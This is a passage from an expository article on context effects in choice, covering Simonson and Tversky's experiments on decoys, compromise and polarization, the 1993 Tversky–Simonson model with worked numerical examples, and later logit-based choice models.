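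A second version used gifts that combined cash with coupons, each good for a book or a compact disc at local stores. In the first three choices, one more coupon cost $15 in cash for one group and $5 for the other. In the final pairs it cost $10, as in a choice between $47 with five coupons and $37 with six. The gift with more cash was chosen by 73% of the students who had seen the $5 rate and 47% of those who had seen the $15 rate.

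If the weights were constant, about the same proportion of each group should have taken the extra coupon, but 27% did in one group and 53% in the other. Letting the weights depend on the local context wouldn't explain the difference, because both groups had the same final choice sets and the difference came from options that were no longer on offer.

The computer result has a sensible explanation, since someone who has seen memory at $4 per K can reasonably conclude that $2 is a good price, and someone who has seen it at 50 cents can conclude the opposite. Simonson and Tversky found the gift result harder to justify. If a person is only just willing to give up $10 for a book coupon, seeing other gifts with rates of $5 or $15 gives that person no reason to change, because the coupon still buys the same book. A student unsure what a coupon was worth might still have taken the rates as a hint.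 The gift choices also weren't purely hypothetical, since one randomly picked student would receive the gift he or she had chosen.

A single earlier choice had about as much effect as three. After one pair in which memory was expensive, 62% of students chose the computer with more memory from the final pair, compared with 32% after a pair in which memory was cheap. In a version with dental insurance, both groups started with the same plan, which covered 80% of costs for $245. The first group could add 5 points of coverage for $95, and the second could add 20 points for $30. Everyone then chose between 65% coverage for $170 and 75% for $220. In the first group, 70% chose the $220 plan, compared with 42% in the second.

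These experiments are also evidence against the idea that a decoy works by making one type of product look popular. If that were so, students who had just looked at tires with long warranties should have leaned toward the longer warranty in the next pair, but they leaned toward the shorter one. Simonson and Tversky also argue against the idea that a decoy works by widening an attribute's range, citing an experiment by Huber and Puto.

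Few researchers have followed up on background contrast. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of context effects from leading marketing journals and found only 16 tests of background contrast, in five articles. Participants did not pay for what they chose in any of those 16 tests.

### Inferior options in the same set

Tradeoff contrast also gives an explanation of the attraction effect. Next to a decoy, the target's terms look good, because moving from the target to the decoy costs something and brings little or nothing in return. The decoy need not be worse on every attribute. Simonson and Tversky tested this with three microwave ovens from the catalog:

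| Oven | Size (cubic feet) | Price after discount | Share without Panasonic II | Share with Panasonic II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | 0.5 | $71 | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic I | 0.8 | $117 | 43% | 60% |
| Panasonic II | 1.1 | $180 | – | 13% |

The first Panasonic was 0.3 cubic feet larger than the Emerson and cost about $45 more. The second Panasonic added another 0.3 cubic feet for $63 more. The Emerson and the first Panasonic were 35% off, while the second Panasonic was only 10% off. The first Panasonic's share rose by 17 points, which was significant in a one-tailed test with 60 students per group.

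Before choosing, all the students had studied five ovens from the catalog, including these three. Those who chose between two ovens therefore knew about the third, so learning that it existed can't explain the difference. But the first Panasonic was the middle option in size and price, so extremeness aversion may have contributed.

Paper towels and facial tissues avoid that complication. Students could feel the samples, and a pilot study had shown that people largely agreed on which towels were better. One group chose among a good towel, a poor towel and a good tissue. The other chose among the same two good products and a poor tissue. The good towel got 63% of choices alongside the poor towel and 52% without it. The good tissue got 42% alongside the poor tissue and 28% without it. Both differences were significant.

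No group chose between only the good towel and the good tissue, but the figures still allow a rough test of regularity. Under regularity, the towel's share in that pair would be at least 63% and the tissue's at least 42%. These add up to 105%, which is impossible, but the 5-point excess is well within sampling error.

The Cross pen experiment did include a two-option group. Students learned that some of them would win $6 and could trade it for a pen, and a tenth of them later received what they had chosen. When the only pen was an elegant Cross, 36% wanted it. When there was also an unattractive pen from a lesser-known brand, 46% wanted the Cross and 2% wanted the other. This is the most striking of the three results, because adding an inferior product made people more willing to give up cash, but it is also the weakest statistically. The 10-point rise was 1.5 times its standard error, and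 in a two-tailed test a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, failed to replicate either this result or the one with towels and tissues.

Simonson and Tversky also mentioned an unpublished study by Payne, Bettman and Simonson in which people chose among bets and then played one for real money. Bets were on average 17% more popular when they dominated another bet in the set. When an out-of-stock product was better than one of the two available, it sometimes reduced that available product's share, sometimes raised it and sometimes had no effect. Simonson and Tversky suspected that the effect depends partly on why people think the product is out of stock, since a shortage can suggest that it sells well or that it doesn't.

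Simonson and Tversky's one example from an actual business is Williams-Sonoma, a kitchenware retailer that sold a bread-baking appliance for $275 and then added a slightly larger one for $429. The larger one sold poorly, but sales of the first almost doubled. There was no comparison group, so growing interest in home bread baking could also explain the increase.

### Enhancement and detraction

If people compare rates of exchange between attributes, a third option should be able to make another option more attractive without being plainly inferior to it. By making the rates easier to compare, the third option should make a slightly good deal look better and a slightly bad one look worse. Simonson and Tversky called these effects enhancement and detraction.

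They tested this with gasoline, after telling students that a higher octane number improves the performance of most cars. The choices included 87 octane at $1.01 a gallon, 93 octane at $1.21, and a 90-octane grade priced at $1.08 for some groups and $1.14 for others. At $1.08, the first three points of octane cost 7 cents and the next three cost 13 cents, so the middle grade is a fairly good deal. At $1.14, those costs are reversed. With only two grades on offer, there is no second price per point of octane to compare with the first. The table shows the middle grade's relative share against each of the others.

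| Price of the middle grade | Rival | Relative share in the pair | Relative share with all three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.08 | 87 octane | 61% | 70% |
| $1.08 | 93 octane | 68% | 88% |
| $1.14 | 87 octane | 42% | 32% |
| $1.14 | 93 octane | 67% | 44% |

All four shares moved in the predicted direction, and so did all four in a similar experiment with computers. The average change was 15 points for both enhancement and detraction. However, with 50 to 60 students per group, only two of the four cases of enhancement and one of the four of detraction were significant at the 5% level. There were no significant violations of regularity.

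Detraction is weak evidence against constant weights. When 87 octane joins the other two grades, it attracts drivers who care most about price. Without it, these drivers would have chosen 90 octane over 93, so the similarity effect reduces the middle grade's share relative to the expensive one even if nobody's tastes change.

Enhancement is the opposite of what the similarity effect predicts, so it is more informative, though extremeness aversion also predicts it. Simonson and Tversky argued for tradeoff contrast because it explains both patterns, while the similarity effect and extremeness aversion each explain only one. They accepted that all three could affect the same data.

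### The middle and the ends

Simonson and Tversky proposed that extremeness aversion arises because people compare each option with all the others on offer and give its disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size.

Suppose three options are evenly spaced, so that each one-step gain in quality comes with a one-step loss on price, and that a one-step advantage counts +1 and a one-step disadvantage counts −2. In any pair, both options have the same score, so people should divide evenly between them. When all three are offered, the middle option scores −1 against each neighbor, for a total of −2. An option at either end scores −1 against the middle one and −2 against the far end, for a total of −3. The middle option has the highest score, although it had no advantage over either of the others in a pair.

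The best-known test used Minolta cameras from a catalog. When 106 students chose between the X-370 at $169.99 and the Maxxum 3000i at $239.99, half picked each. Another 115 students could also choose the Maxxum 7000i at $469.99. In that group, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

Adding the top camera took 28 points from the cheapest camera's share and none from the middle one's, although one would expect the top camera to attract mostly people who would otherwise have bought the next best. The middle camera's share relative to the cheapest rose from 50% to 72%, an increase of more than three times the standard error. Its total share rose from 50% to 57%, which was too small an increase to establish a violation of regularity. Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern when students looked over five cameras before choosing, so the result doesn't depend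 on one group knowing more about the market. Tradeoff contrast could still contribute to the result, because the middle camera costs $70 more than the cheapest, while the top camera costs $230 more than the middle one.

Simonson and Tversky used portable grills whose sizes and weights were evenly spaced, like the attributes of the calculators in Simonson's earlier work. A grill with 280 square inches of cooking area got 44% of choices when it was the middle one of three, 29% when it was the largest and 26% when it was the smallest.

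Later work raised doubts about which option people see as the compromise. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, asked students to choose among products rated on two attributes, with the same scale for both. An option with equal ratings, such as 60 and 60, got 57% to 60% of choices whether it was in the middle or at one end. When the option with equal ratings was at one end, the middle option got 21%, compared with 44% in sets where no option had equal ratings. People may therefore judge how extreme an option is partly from its own scores, regardless of the other options.

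### Polarization

In the grill and calculator experiments, people avoided both extreme options. When one of the attributes was price, they often avoided only the cheapest option, a pattern Simonson and Tversky called polarization. One of their examples used three cassette players: an Emerson at $39.99, a mid-range Sony at $64.99 and a top Sony at $149.99.

| Options on offer | Emerson | Mid-range Sony | Top Sony |
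|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and mid-range Sony | 45% | 55% | – |
| Mid-range and top Sony | – | 40% | 60% |
| Emerson and top Sony | 51% | – | 49% |
| All three | 9% | 48% | 43% |

The Emerson and the top Sony were about equally popular when students chose between those two. Adding the mid-range Sony took 42 percentage points from the Emerson and only 6 from the top Sony. The two Sonys share a brand, so under the similarity effect the top Sony should have lost more. The mid-range Sony's share relative to the Emerson rose from 55% when only those two were offered to 84% when all three were. Its share relative to the top Sony rose from 40% to 53%, which could be due to chance.

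One would expect this if disadvantages in quality count extra but disadvantages in price don't. The cheap Emerson is then penalized in comparison with both Sonys, the mid-range Sony only in comparison with the top one, and the top Sony not at all. Simply giving quality more weight in sets of three would also hurt the Emerson, but it should help the top Sony against the mid-range one too, and there is no sign of that in the data.

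Simonson and Tversky found the same pattern with binoculars, without using any brand names. When students chose between a pair with 7X magnification at $20 and a pair with 17X at $44, 45% chose the 7X pair and 55% chose the 17X pair. Simonson and Tversky then added a 12X pair, priced at $28, $32 or $36 for different groups. The 7X pair's share fell to 12%, 17% and 5%, respectively. At $36 the 12X pair was poor value, and the 17X pair's share rose to 71%.

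In six of seven such tests with binoculars, dental insurance and computers, adding a middle option significantly reduced the cheap option's share relative to the expensive one's. Simonson and Tversky also counted five violations of regularity, in which the expensive option's total share rose. Some of these rises, such as from 43% to 45% for one insurance plan, were too small to distinguish from chance with about 40 to 60 students per group.

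Simonson and Tversky were not sure why the lowest quality puts people off more than the highest price. They guessed that quality seems more important because it is the purpose of a purchase and price is only the means, and that the worst of three options looks less acceptable than the worse of two. If so, polarization should also occur without prices whenever one attribute matters more than the other. They found it in choices among compact disc players, where it favored sound quality over the number of programmable tracks, and among bets, where it favored the chance of winning over the amount.

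*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) fits this asymmetry between price and quality. It combined 142 experimental results and found that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. The effect tended to be weaker when the options traded price against quality and when researchers compared pairs with sets of three, as Simonson and Tversky did in their polarization studies. It also depended on how researchers measured it, and different measures sometimes led to opposite conclusions about what strengthens it. Lang counted only three tests of polarization, all in one article, against 134 of the compromise effect.

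## The Tversky and Simonson model of 1993

The 1992 experiments left two kinds of result to explain. Options that people had seen earlier changed their later choices, and so did the other options in the current set. Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a formula with a separate part for each. For a person who has already seen the options in a background B and now chooses from the set S, the value of option x is

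V(x) = w(B)·t(x) + θ × (sum of R(x, y) over all rivals y in S)

The weighted sum w(B)·t(x) comes from the constant-weights model, but here the weights depend on the background. In the comparison term, R(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the relative advantage of x over the rival y, and θ (theta) sets how much these comparisons count. If θ is zero and the background stays the same, the model reduces to the constant-weights model.

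### How earlier options move the weights

The weighted sum is based on the contingent weighting model of 1988, but the weights in the 1993 model depend on the background rather than on whether people are choosing or matching. The scores t(x) stay fixed, so an extra 200K of memory is the same amount to everyone, but the weight of memory relative to money can rise or fall. The direction follows from tradeoff contrast, in which people give memory more weight relative to money after seeing it sell at a high price.

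The computer experiment of 1992 shows how this works. Let each dollar have a weight of 1 and each K of memory a weight of w. One of the final pairs was 640K for $1,380 and 840K for $1,780. The second computer has 200K more and costs $400 more, so a student should choose it if 200w is greater than 400, that is, if w is greater than 2. (In the other final pair, 64K cost another $128, so the cutoff is the same.) Suppose a student's w is 2.4 after seeing memory at $4 per K and 1.6 after seeing it at 50 cents per K. The extra 200K is then worth $480 to the student in the first case and $320 in the second, so the student pays the extra $400 only in the first case.

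Leaving random variation aside, the 1992 result means that w was above 2 for 52% of the students who had seen expensive memory and 18% of those who had seen cheap memory. If the groups were alike to begin with, the background must have determined whether w was above 2 for about a third of the students. The percentages don't measure how far w moved. A student whose w would be 2.05 after one background and 1.95 after the other affects the result as much as a student whose w would be 4 after one and 1 after the other.

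The comparison term can't explain this difference, because both groups chose between the same final pairs. In the microwave oven experiment the background was the same for everyone and only the choice set differed, so in the model the first Panasonic's gain comes from the comparison term.

Outside an experiment, the two parts are harder to separate because the options in one choice set become part of the background for later choices. Applying the formula to a real shopper also requires deciding which earlier options belong in the background B and how long they stay there. In the classroom, a single earlier pair was enough to shift the weights.

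### Relative advantage

To find R(x, y), first take the attributes on which x is better than y and add up its leads. Call the total A, for advantage. Then take the attributes on which y is better. Put each of y's leads through a function δ (delta) that makes it larger, and add up the results. Call this total D, for disadvantage. The relative advantage is

R(x, y) = A / (A + D)

The function δ makes disadvantages count for more than advantages of the same size, as Simonson and Tversky had proposed in 1992 to explain extremeness aversion. In the 1993 model δ is also convex, so it rises more and more steeply. For example, δ(t) = t + t² turns a lead of 1 into 2, a lead of 2 into 6 and a lead of 3 into 12.

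If x is better than y on one attribute and no worse on any other, D is zero and R(x, y) is 1, however small the difference. In the opposite case R(x, y) is 0. (If the two options are identical, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it needs a special rule.) Most comparisons lie in between. When each of two options leads the other by t on one attribute, the example function gives each of them a relative advantage of

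t / (t + t + t²) = 1 / (2 + t)

This is 1/3 for leads of 1 and 1/4 for leads of 2. Both options score below one half because each one's disadvantage counts for more than its advantage, and both scores fall as the options get further apart.

### A decoy, step by step

Two options, x = (4, 2) and y = (2, 4), each have scores on two attributes. Both attributes have a weight of 1, so both weighted sums are 6. Each option leads the other by 2 on one attribute, so both relative advantages are 1/4. With θ = 1, both values are 6.25, so people should choose the two options equally often.

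Now add z = (3, 2). It is worse than x on the first attribute and equal to x on the second, while y is worse than z on the first attribute and better on the second. So z is a decoy, x is the target and y is the competitor. The new comparisons are:

- x against z: x leads by 1 and has no disadvantage, so R(x, z) = 1 and R(z, x) = 0.
- y against z: y leads by 2 on the second attribute. The lead of z on the first attribute is 1, which δ turns into 2. So R(y, z) = 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5.
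- z against y: z leads by 1, and δ turns the lead of y from 2 into 6. So R(z, y) = 1/(1 + 6), or about 0.14.

| Option | Weighted sum | Against x | Against y | Against z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (4, 2) | 6 | – | 0.25 | 1.00 | 7.25 |
| y = (2, 4) | 6 | 0.25 | – | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| z = (3, 2) | 5 | 0.00 | 0.14 | – | 5.14 |

The decoy raises the value of both original options but raises the target's value twice as much. The attribute weights do not change.

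The formula gives values, which must then be converted into choice shares. With multinomial logit, x gets 50% of choices in the pair. When z is added, x gets about 58%, y gets 35% and z gets 7%. The target's total share rises, as it did for some targets in the experiments of Huber, Payne and Puto.

An inferior option favors neither of the other two if both dominate it. For example, adding (1, 1) to the pair gives x and y one point each, so the difference between them stays at zero. In this model, the target dominates a good decoy, while the competitor is better than the decoy on one attribute but worse on another.

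This lets the model predict where a decoy should lie. The four positions that Huber and colleagues tried can be converted into scores by counting 10 points of beer quality, or 40 cents, as one point. The next table shows the results of applying the same δ, θ and logit step to each position, alongside the average gains across the six products.

| Position of the decoy | Scores | Target's value minus competitor's | Target's predicted gain | Average gain in 1982 |
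|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | (4, 1) | 0.67 | 11 points | 13 points |
| Extreme range | (4, 0) | 0.60 | 13 points | 13 points |
| Frequency | (3, 2) | 0.50 | 8 points | 4 points |
| Range and frequency | (3, 1) | 0.40 | 8 points | 8 points |

In both the model and the data, decoys that match the target on its strong attribute help the target most. Such a decoy has the target's full lead of 2 over the competitor on that attribute, so the competitor beats it less clearly. Doubling the drop in quality makes little difference in either, and the formula does not directly use the range of quality.

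The close match in size is luck, because the function and θ were picked for easy arithmetic. The order of the predicted gains is also less secure than it looks. The difference in value between target and competitor is smallest for the decoy that is worse on both attributes. Its predicted gain in the table matches that of the frequency decoy only because logit gives it a smaller share of choices, which leaves more for the target.

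### Why the middle option gains

Replacing the decoy with (3, 3), which lies midway between x and y, gives all three options a weighted sum of 6. The two options in each pair have equal values, so people should divide evenly between them.

When all three options are on offer, the middle one has two near neighbors, and each comparison adds 1/3 to its value. Its value is 6 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 6.67. An option at either end has one near neighbor and one more distant option to be compared with, so its value is 6 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 6.58. This produces the compromise effect, in which the middle option leads although it had no lead in any pair.

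The lead depends on the shape of δ. Write R(1) for the relative advantage when two options lead each other by 1, and R(2) for the relative advantage when they lead each other by 2. The middle option's comparisons add up to R(1) + R(1), and those of an end option add up to R(1) + R(2). The middle option therefore leads only if R(1) is greater than R(2), which requires

1/(1 + δ(1)) > 2/(2 + δ(2)), or δ(2) > 2·δ(1)

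Doubling a disadvantage must more than double its effect. If disadvantages count three times as much as advantages, so that δ(t) = 3t, R is 1/4 at every distance and all three options tie.

Loss aversion in its simplest form, in which losses count a fixed number of times as much as gains, does not produce a compromise effect in the 1993 model. If people subtracted disadvantages from advantages, counting each disadvantage double would be enough to put the middle option ahead. The model divides instead, so any constant multiplier has the same effect at every distance.

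With θ = 1, the effect is also small, since the logit step gives the middle option 35% of choices, hardly more than a third. Raising θ to 5 brings this to 43%, close to the 44% that the middle grill got in the 1992 experiments. But the same θ would raise the target's share in the decoy example from 50% to 92%, far more than anyone observed. Getting both effects to a realistic size would require changing δ as well.

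Polarization, in which people avoid the cheapest option but not the most expensive one, requires a different δ for each attribute. Let the first score be low price and the second quality, so that (4, 2) is the cheap option and (2, 4) the top one. Suppose that a disadvantage of t in quality still counts as t + t², while a disadvantage of t in price counts as t. When only the cheap and top options are on offer, the comparison term gives them 0.25 and 0.50. When the middle option is added, the totals are 0.58 for the cheap option, 0.83 for the middle one and 1.00 for the top one. The cheap option's deficit against the top one therefore grows from 0.25 to 0.42.

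If people instead start with the middle and top options, the top option is 0.17 ahead, and adding the cheap one doesn't change that. The choices among cassette players roughly followed this pattern.

The model fits the gasoline experiment less well. Suppose one point of score stands for three points of octane or for 10 cents a gallon, and both attributes use t + t². At $1.08, where the middle grade is a good deal, the comparison term puts it 0.20 ahead of 87 octane in the pair and 0.34 ahead once 93 octane is available, which matches the enhancement in the data. At $1.14, where the middle grade is a poor deal, it should fall further behind 87 octane when 93 octane is added. But it is 0.14 behind in the pair and 0.13 behind with all three, so the model does not produce detraction.

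The gain from being in the middle cancels the harm from a poor rate of exchange. With a proportional function such as δ(t) = 2t, the model does produce detraction, but the compromise effect disappears. Tradeoff contrast and extremeness aversion therefore need different forms of δ here, but the model uses one term for both. This may not be a serious failure, because the evidence for detraction was weak.

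### Similar options

The similarity effect is a bigger problem. In *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001) proved that the 1993 model cannot produce this effect under the assumptions that produce the compromise effect. Tversky and Simonson had not tried to apply their model to similar options, but Roe and colleagues pointed out that nothing in the model prevents doing so.

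Their proof starts with two equally attractive options, x and y, each of which leads the other by a on one attribute. A third option s is almost the same as x, but slightly better on the attribute where x is strong and slightly worse on the other. Call these small differences e. All three weighted sums are equal, and x and y still get the same amount from their comparison with each other. Only their comparisons with s can separate them:

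- x and s lead each other by e, so x gains θ × R(e).
- y and s lead each other by a + e, so y gains θ × R(a + e).

For a similarity effect, s must hurt x more than y, so y must end up with the higher value. That requires R(a + e) to be greater than R(e). But if δ is strictly convex, R falls as the distance grows, so R(e) is larger and x has the higher value. If δ is proportional, the two gains are equal and there is still no similarity effect. Only a δ that grows less than proportionally would produce the effect, and then the middle option would do worse in the compromise problem. Roe and colleagues noted that the compromise effect requires the same inequality that rules out the similarity effect.

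The failure appears when s = (4.1, 1.9), a near copy of x, is added to the earlier options x = (4, 2) and y = (2, 4). With δ(t) = t + t² and θ = 1, the values are about 6.73 for x, 6.49 for y and 6.72 for s. The logit step then gives x and s 36% each and y 28%. Intuitively, y should get about half, like the car in the bus problem, and even Luce's rule would give it a third. The 1993 model does worse because x and s differ so little that each gains more from comparison with the other than y gains from comparison with either.

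This happens because the three options lie on a straight line with x between s and y, which makes x a compromise option, though a very lopsided one. Moving s to (3.9, 2.1), on the other side of x, makes s the middle option, but x is still much closer to s than y is and so still gains more from the comparison.

The proof concerns only the values, so a different random part could still produce the similarity effect. The logit step gives every option an independent random part. If x and s instead had almost the same one, as in the correlated-error models of the 1970s, they would mostly take choices from each other, and y could keep nearly half. The comparison term would still push weakly in the other direction. Roe and colleagues wanted a single set of principles for all three effects, and proposed a model of how preferences develop during deliberation.

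### The version in later papers

Much of the later literature describes the 1993 model in a simpler form. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write the value of x in the choice set C as

u(x | C) = w(C)·t(x)

This version has no comparison term. The weights depend on the options on offer, because certain options make some attributes more salient than others. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) uses the same kind of formula, adding to a person's usual weights an adjustment that depends on the choice set. In its example, someone choosing a restaurant has usual weights of −1, 1 and 1 on price, speed and wine selection, but might have weights of −1, 2 and 0 when the only options are a burger place and a taco place.

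In the 1993 model, the background changes the attribute weights, while the current set acts through comparisons between pairs of options. In the paper's abstract, contingent weighting captures the background and "a binary comparison process" describes the local context. The distinction matters because the two versions predict different choices.

The simplified version does not account for options that are no longer on offer, so it cannot explain the result of the computer experiment. One could let w depend on past sets as well, but that would bring back the background of the original model.

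The compromise effect distinguishes the two models even when people have seen no earlier options. For any weights, the weighted sum of (3, 3) is exactly halfway between those of (4, 2) and (2, 4). With weights of 3 and 1, for example, (4, 2) scores 14, (3, 3) scores 12 and (2, 4) scores 10. The middle option can tie with the others but can never beat both, so when the scores are evenly spaced, no function w(C) can make it the most valuable of the three. The original model can, because its comparison term is not a weighted sum. A lead on one attribute and a deficit on another enter the same fraction, which cannot be split into one term for each attribute.

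This is also why the 1993 model fits awkwardly into the family of theories where *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) places it. Those theories start from a simple sum over attributes and typically replace each attribute's term with one that also depends on the other options.

With a decoy, the two versions can give the same choice shares. In the worked example, the values of x, y and z were 7.25, 6.75 and 5.14. Weights of about 2.11 on the first attribute and 1.86 on the second give the same differences between the three options, and therefore the same logit shares. Someone who saw only these shares could not tell whether the decoy had changed the weights or had made x look good by comparison.

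Adding a fourth option, (5, 1), could help show how the decoy works. This option is even stronger than x on the first attribute but does not dominate the decoy. If the decoy works by raising the weight on the first attribute relative to the second, (5, 1) should benefit more than x. If it works through comparisons, x should benefit more, because x gains a full point from the decoy and (5, 1) only half a point.

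People who estimate choice models from data prefer the simplified version, w(C)·t(x), because it has one component instead of two and fits easily into logit. But if it failed to fit compromise data, that would not be evidence against the model that Tversky and Simonson proposed.

### Choosing the functions

To use the original model, a researcher must supply the scores t(x), a rule for how the background changes the weights, the function δ and the number θ. δ must be convex, but many convex functions are possible, and different choices can lead to the same prediction about one effect and different predictions about another.

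With the steeper function δ(t) = t + t⁴ and θ at about 1.8, the middle option in the compromise example gets 43% of choices, the same as with t + t² and θ = 5. But the decoy now raises the target's share to 68%, compared with 92% for the earlier combination. An experiment on compromise alone could not distinguish the two combinations. Estimating δ and θ together would require data on both effects for the same kind of product, and much larger groups than in most of the 1992 experiments.

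The number of options also matters, because the comparison term is a sum over rivals and each rival adds between 0 and θ. The term can add at most 2θ to an option's value in a set of three, but up to 9θ in a set of ten, while the weighted sum stays the same. Taken literally, the model predicts that context matters more in a shop with ten laptops than in one with three. It would also require a buyer to make 45 pairwise comparisons among the ten. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* assumes instead that each option's influence is diluted in a large set, and divides the sum of the influences by the number of options.

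Seshadri and colleagues objected that the attributes and weight functions have to be engineered by hand, and that Tversky and Simonson gave no procedure for learning them from people's choices. Both objections apply to the original formula as much as to the simplified one. A researcher can show that some δ and θ reproduce a known effect, as the examples above do for decoys and compromises. But predicting the sales of a new laptop would require estimates of all these quantities for actual buyers, which the 1993 paper gave no way to obtain.

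## What shifting weights do to independence, regularity and random utility

The simplified version of the 1993 model, in which an option's value is w(C)·t(x), needs only one change to multinomial logit. The attribute scores stay the same, but each choice set C has its own weights. The log-odds between two options become

ln[P_C(x)/P_C(y)] = w(C)·(t(x) − t(y))

Within any one choice set this is an ordinary logit model, because the odds between x and y depend only on their scores and that set's weights. But IIA requires those odds to be the same in every set that contains both options, and adding an option can change them by changing the weights.

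Option x scores 4 on the first attribute and 2 on the second, and option y scores 2 and 4. If both weights are 0.5 when only these two are on offer, each option is worth 3 and gets 50% of choices. If adding a third option, z, changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, x is worth 3.2 and y is worth 2.8. The log-odds of choosing x over y are the difference in value, 0.4, which gives odds of about 1.5 to 1. Among choices of either x or y, the share of x is therefore about 60%, whereas under IIA it would still be 50%.

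Whether the total share of x also rises depends on how often people choose z. The table compares two decoys that x dominates but y does not, assuming that both decoys change the weights in the same way.

| Options on offer | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 50% | 50% | – |
| x, y and z = (3, 2) | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| x, y and z = (3, 0) | 52% | 35% | 13% |

Both decoys break IIA, but only the less popular one breaks regularity. With this change in weights, x's total share rises if z gets less than about one sixth of choices.

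IIA can fail even if people's rate of exchange between the attributes stays the same. If the weights go from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.6), for example, the rate doesn't change, but people choose more consistently and the relative share of x rises from 60% to 65%. Scaling both weights by the same factor can't, however, reverse the order of two options. So if people choose y more often than x from the pair, and x more often than y once z is available, then in this model their rate of exchange must have changed.

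### Universal logit

One can go further and let each option's whole utility depend on the choice set. McFadden and colleagues introduced this model, the universal or "mother" logit, in 1977:

P_C(x) = exp(u(x|C)) / (sum of exp(u(y|C)) over all y in C)

Here u(x|C) can be any number, for every option x in every set C. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model is universal, meaning that it can fit any set of choice shares above zero. If u(x|C) is the logarithm of the observed share of x in C, the exponential turns it back into that share, and the denominator is 1 because the shares add up to 1.

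This flexibility requires many parameters. Seshadri and colleagues count (n − 2)·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 free parameters in universal logit for n options, compared with n − 1 in ordinary logit. With three options, the counts are 5 and 2, and with ten they are 4,097 and 9. Universal logit also can't use choices from one set to predict choices from another. In one of their examples, three options have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. If only the first two were offered, IIA implies that the first would get 8/9 of choices, while universal logit allows it any share.

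The utility u(x|C) can be split into a basic value for x, an effect of each rival, an effect of each pair of rivals, and so on. Zhang and colleagues describe a decoy effect as a positive effect of one rival and a compromise effect as a positive effect of two extreme options together. But a compromise effect can arise without pair effects. The comparison term in the 1993 model adds up the effects of single rivals and still puts the middle option ahead.

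*Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) observes that most applications of universal logit are inconsistent with random utility, because a third option changes the difference in utility between the other two.<br>

The word "most" in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* matters, because utilities that depend on the set can still produce shares that fit a random utility model. The decoy (3, 2) is an example. Suppose that both weights are 0.5 in every pair, so that x and y each get 62% of choices against z. A population with the following fixed rankings would make the same choices, both in the pairs and in the set of three:

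| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | 32% |
| x, z, y | 13% |
| y, x, z | 17% |
| y, z, x | 13% |
| z, x, y | 5% |
| z, y, x | 20% |

No one in this population changes their preferences when z is added, so the choice shares alone can't show whether the weights shifted or people had different fixed tastes. With the decoy (3, 0), no population with fixed tastes can produce the observed shares, because the total share of x rises when the decoy is added.

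### When the weights can fit any shares

Weights are less flexible than free utilities, because there is only one weight per attribute. In small sets, however, this may not restrict the shares at all. Take a set of n options and pick one of them, r, as a reference. To reproduce the observed shares, the weights must satisfy

w(C)·(t(x) − t(r)) = ln[P_C(x)/P_C(r)]

for each of the other n − 1 options. These are n − 1 linear equations with one unknown per attribute. If the attribute differences on the left are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others, the equations have a solution for any shares above zero. With two attributes, this covers every set of three options that don't lie on a straight line.

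For example, suppose that 10% of people choose x = (4, 2), 20% choose y = (2, 4) and 70% choose the decoy (3, 2). Weights of −1.95 and −1.60 reproduce these shares exactly. Negative weights mean that people want low scores, so a researcher would probably rule them out. If both weights must be positive, the decoy can never be chosen more often than x, which dominates it. But the decoy can still raise the share of either x or y. If 2% of people choose the decoy, weights of about 3.7 and 2.9 give x 80% and y 18%, while weights of about 2.2 and 2.9 give x 18% and y 80%.

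For sets like these, the model makes predictions only if the researcher restricts how w(C) depends on C. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* lets the weights change linearly with the average attribute scores in the set. With two attributes, six numbers determine the weights in every set, so estimates from some sets give predictions for others.

A similar condition applies to populations in which each person's weights are constant but weights differ between people. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, proved that such a population can approximate every random utility model arbitrarily closely if and only if the attribute differences are linearly independent. Linear independence requires at least n − 1 attributes for n options, and many applied studies have far fewer.

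Chang and colleagues illustrated the problem with four DVDs described by price per disc and number of helpful review votes. Weights on these two attributes could produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. If the shop stopped selling the second DVD, the fourth DVD's share could rise by at most 11 percentage points, whatever the distribution of weights. Adding the squares and the product of the two attributes removed the restriction. Even then, shares always satisfy regularity if the weights stay constant across sets of options, but can violate it if the weights depend on the set.

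### Options on a straight line

When the attribute differences aren't linearly independent, the model makes predictions that hold for all weights. With the options (5, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4), for example, the step from (4, 2) to (5, 1) is half as long as the step from (2, 4) to (4, 2), and in the same direction. So if (4, 2) outsells (2, 4) by 4 to 1, then (5, 1) must outsell (4, 2) by 2 to 1.

Reweighting can't make a middle option the most valuable of the three, and in logit this sets an exact limit on its share. Let m lie between x and z on a straight line, so that t(m) = λt(x) + (1 − λ)t(z) for some λ between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the weights gives the same relation between the three values. In logit, the log-probability of each option is its value minus a number that is the same for all three, so

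ln P(m) = λ·ln P(x) + (1 − λ)·ln P(z)

A weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, so m can never have the largest share. If the options are evenly spaced, P(m) is the square root of P(x)·P(z), which is at most one third.

The grills and calculators in Simonson and Tversky's studies were evenly spaced on both attributes. The last column shows what the middle option's share would have to be, given the shares of the options at the ends.

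| Options on offer | Low end | Middle | High end | Middle, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grills of 160, 220 and 280 sq. in. | 31% | 40% | 29% | 30% |
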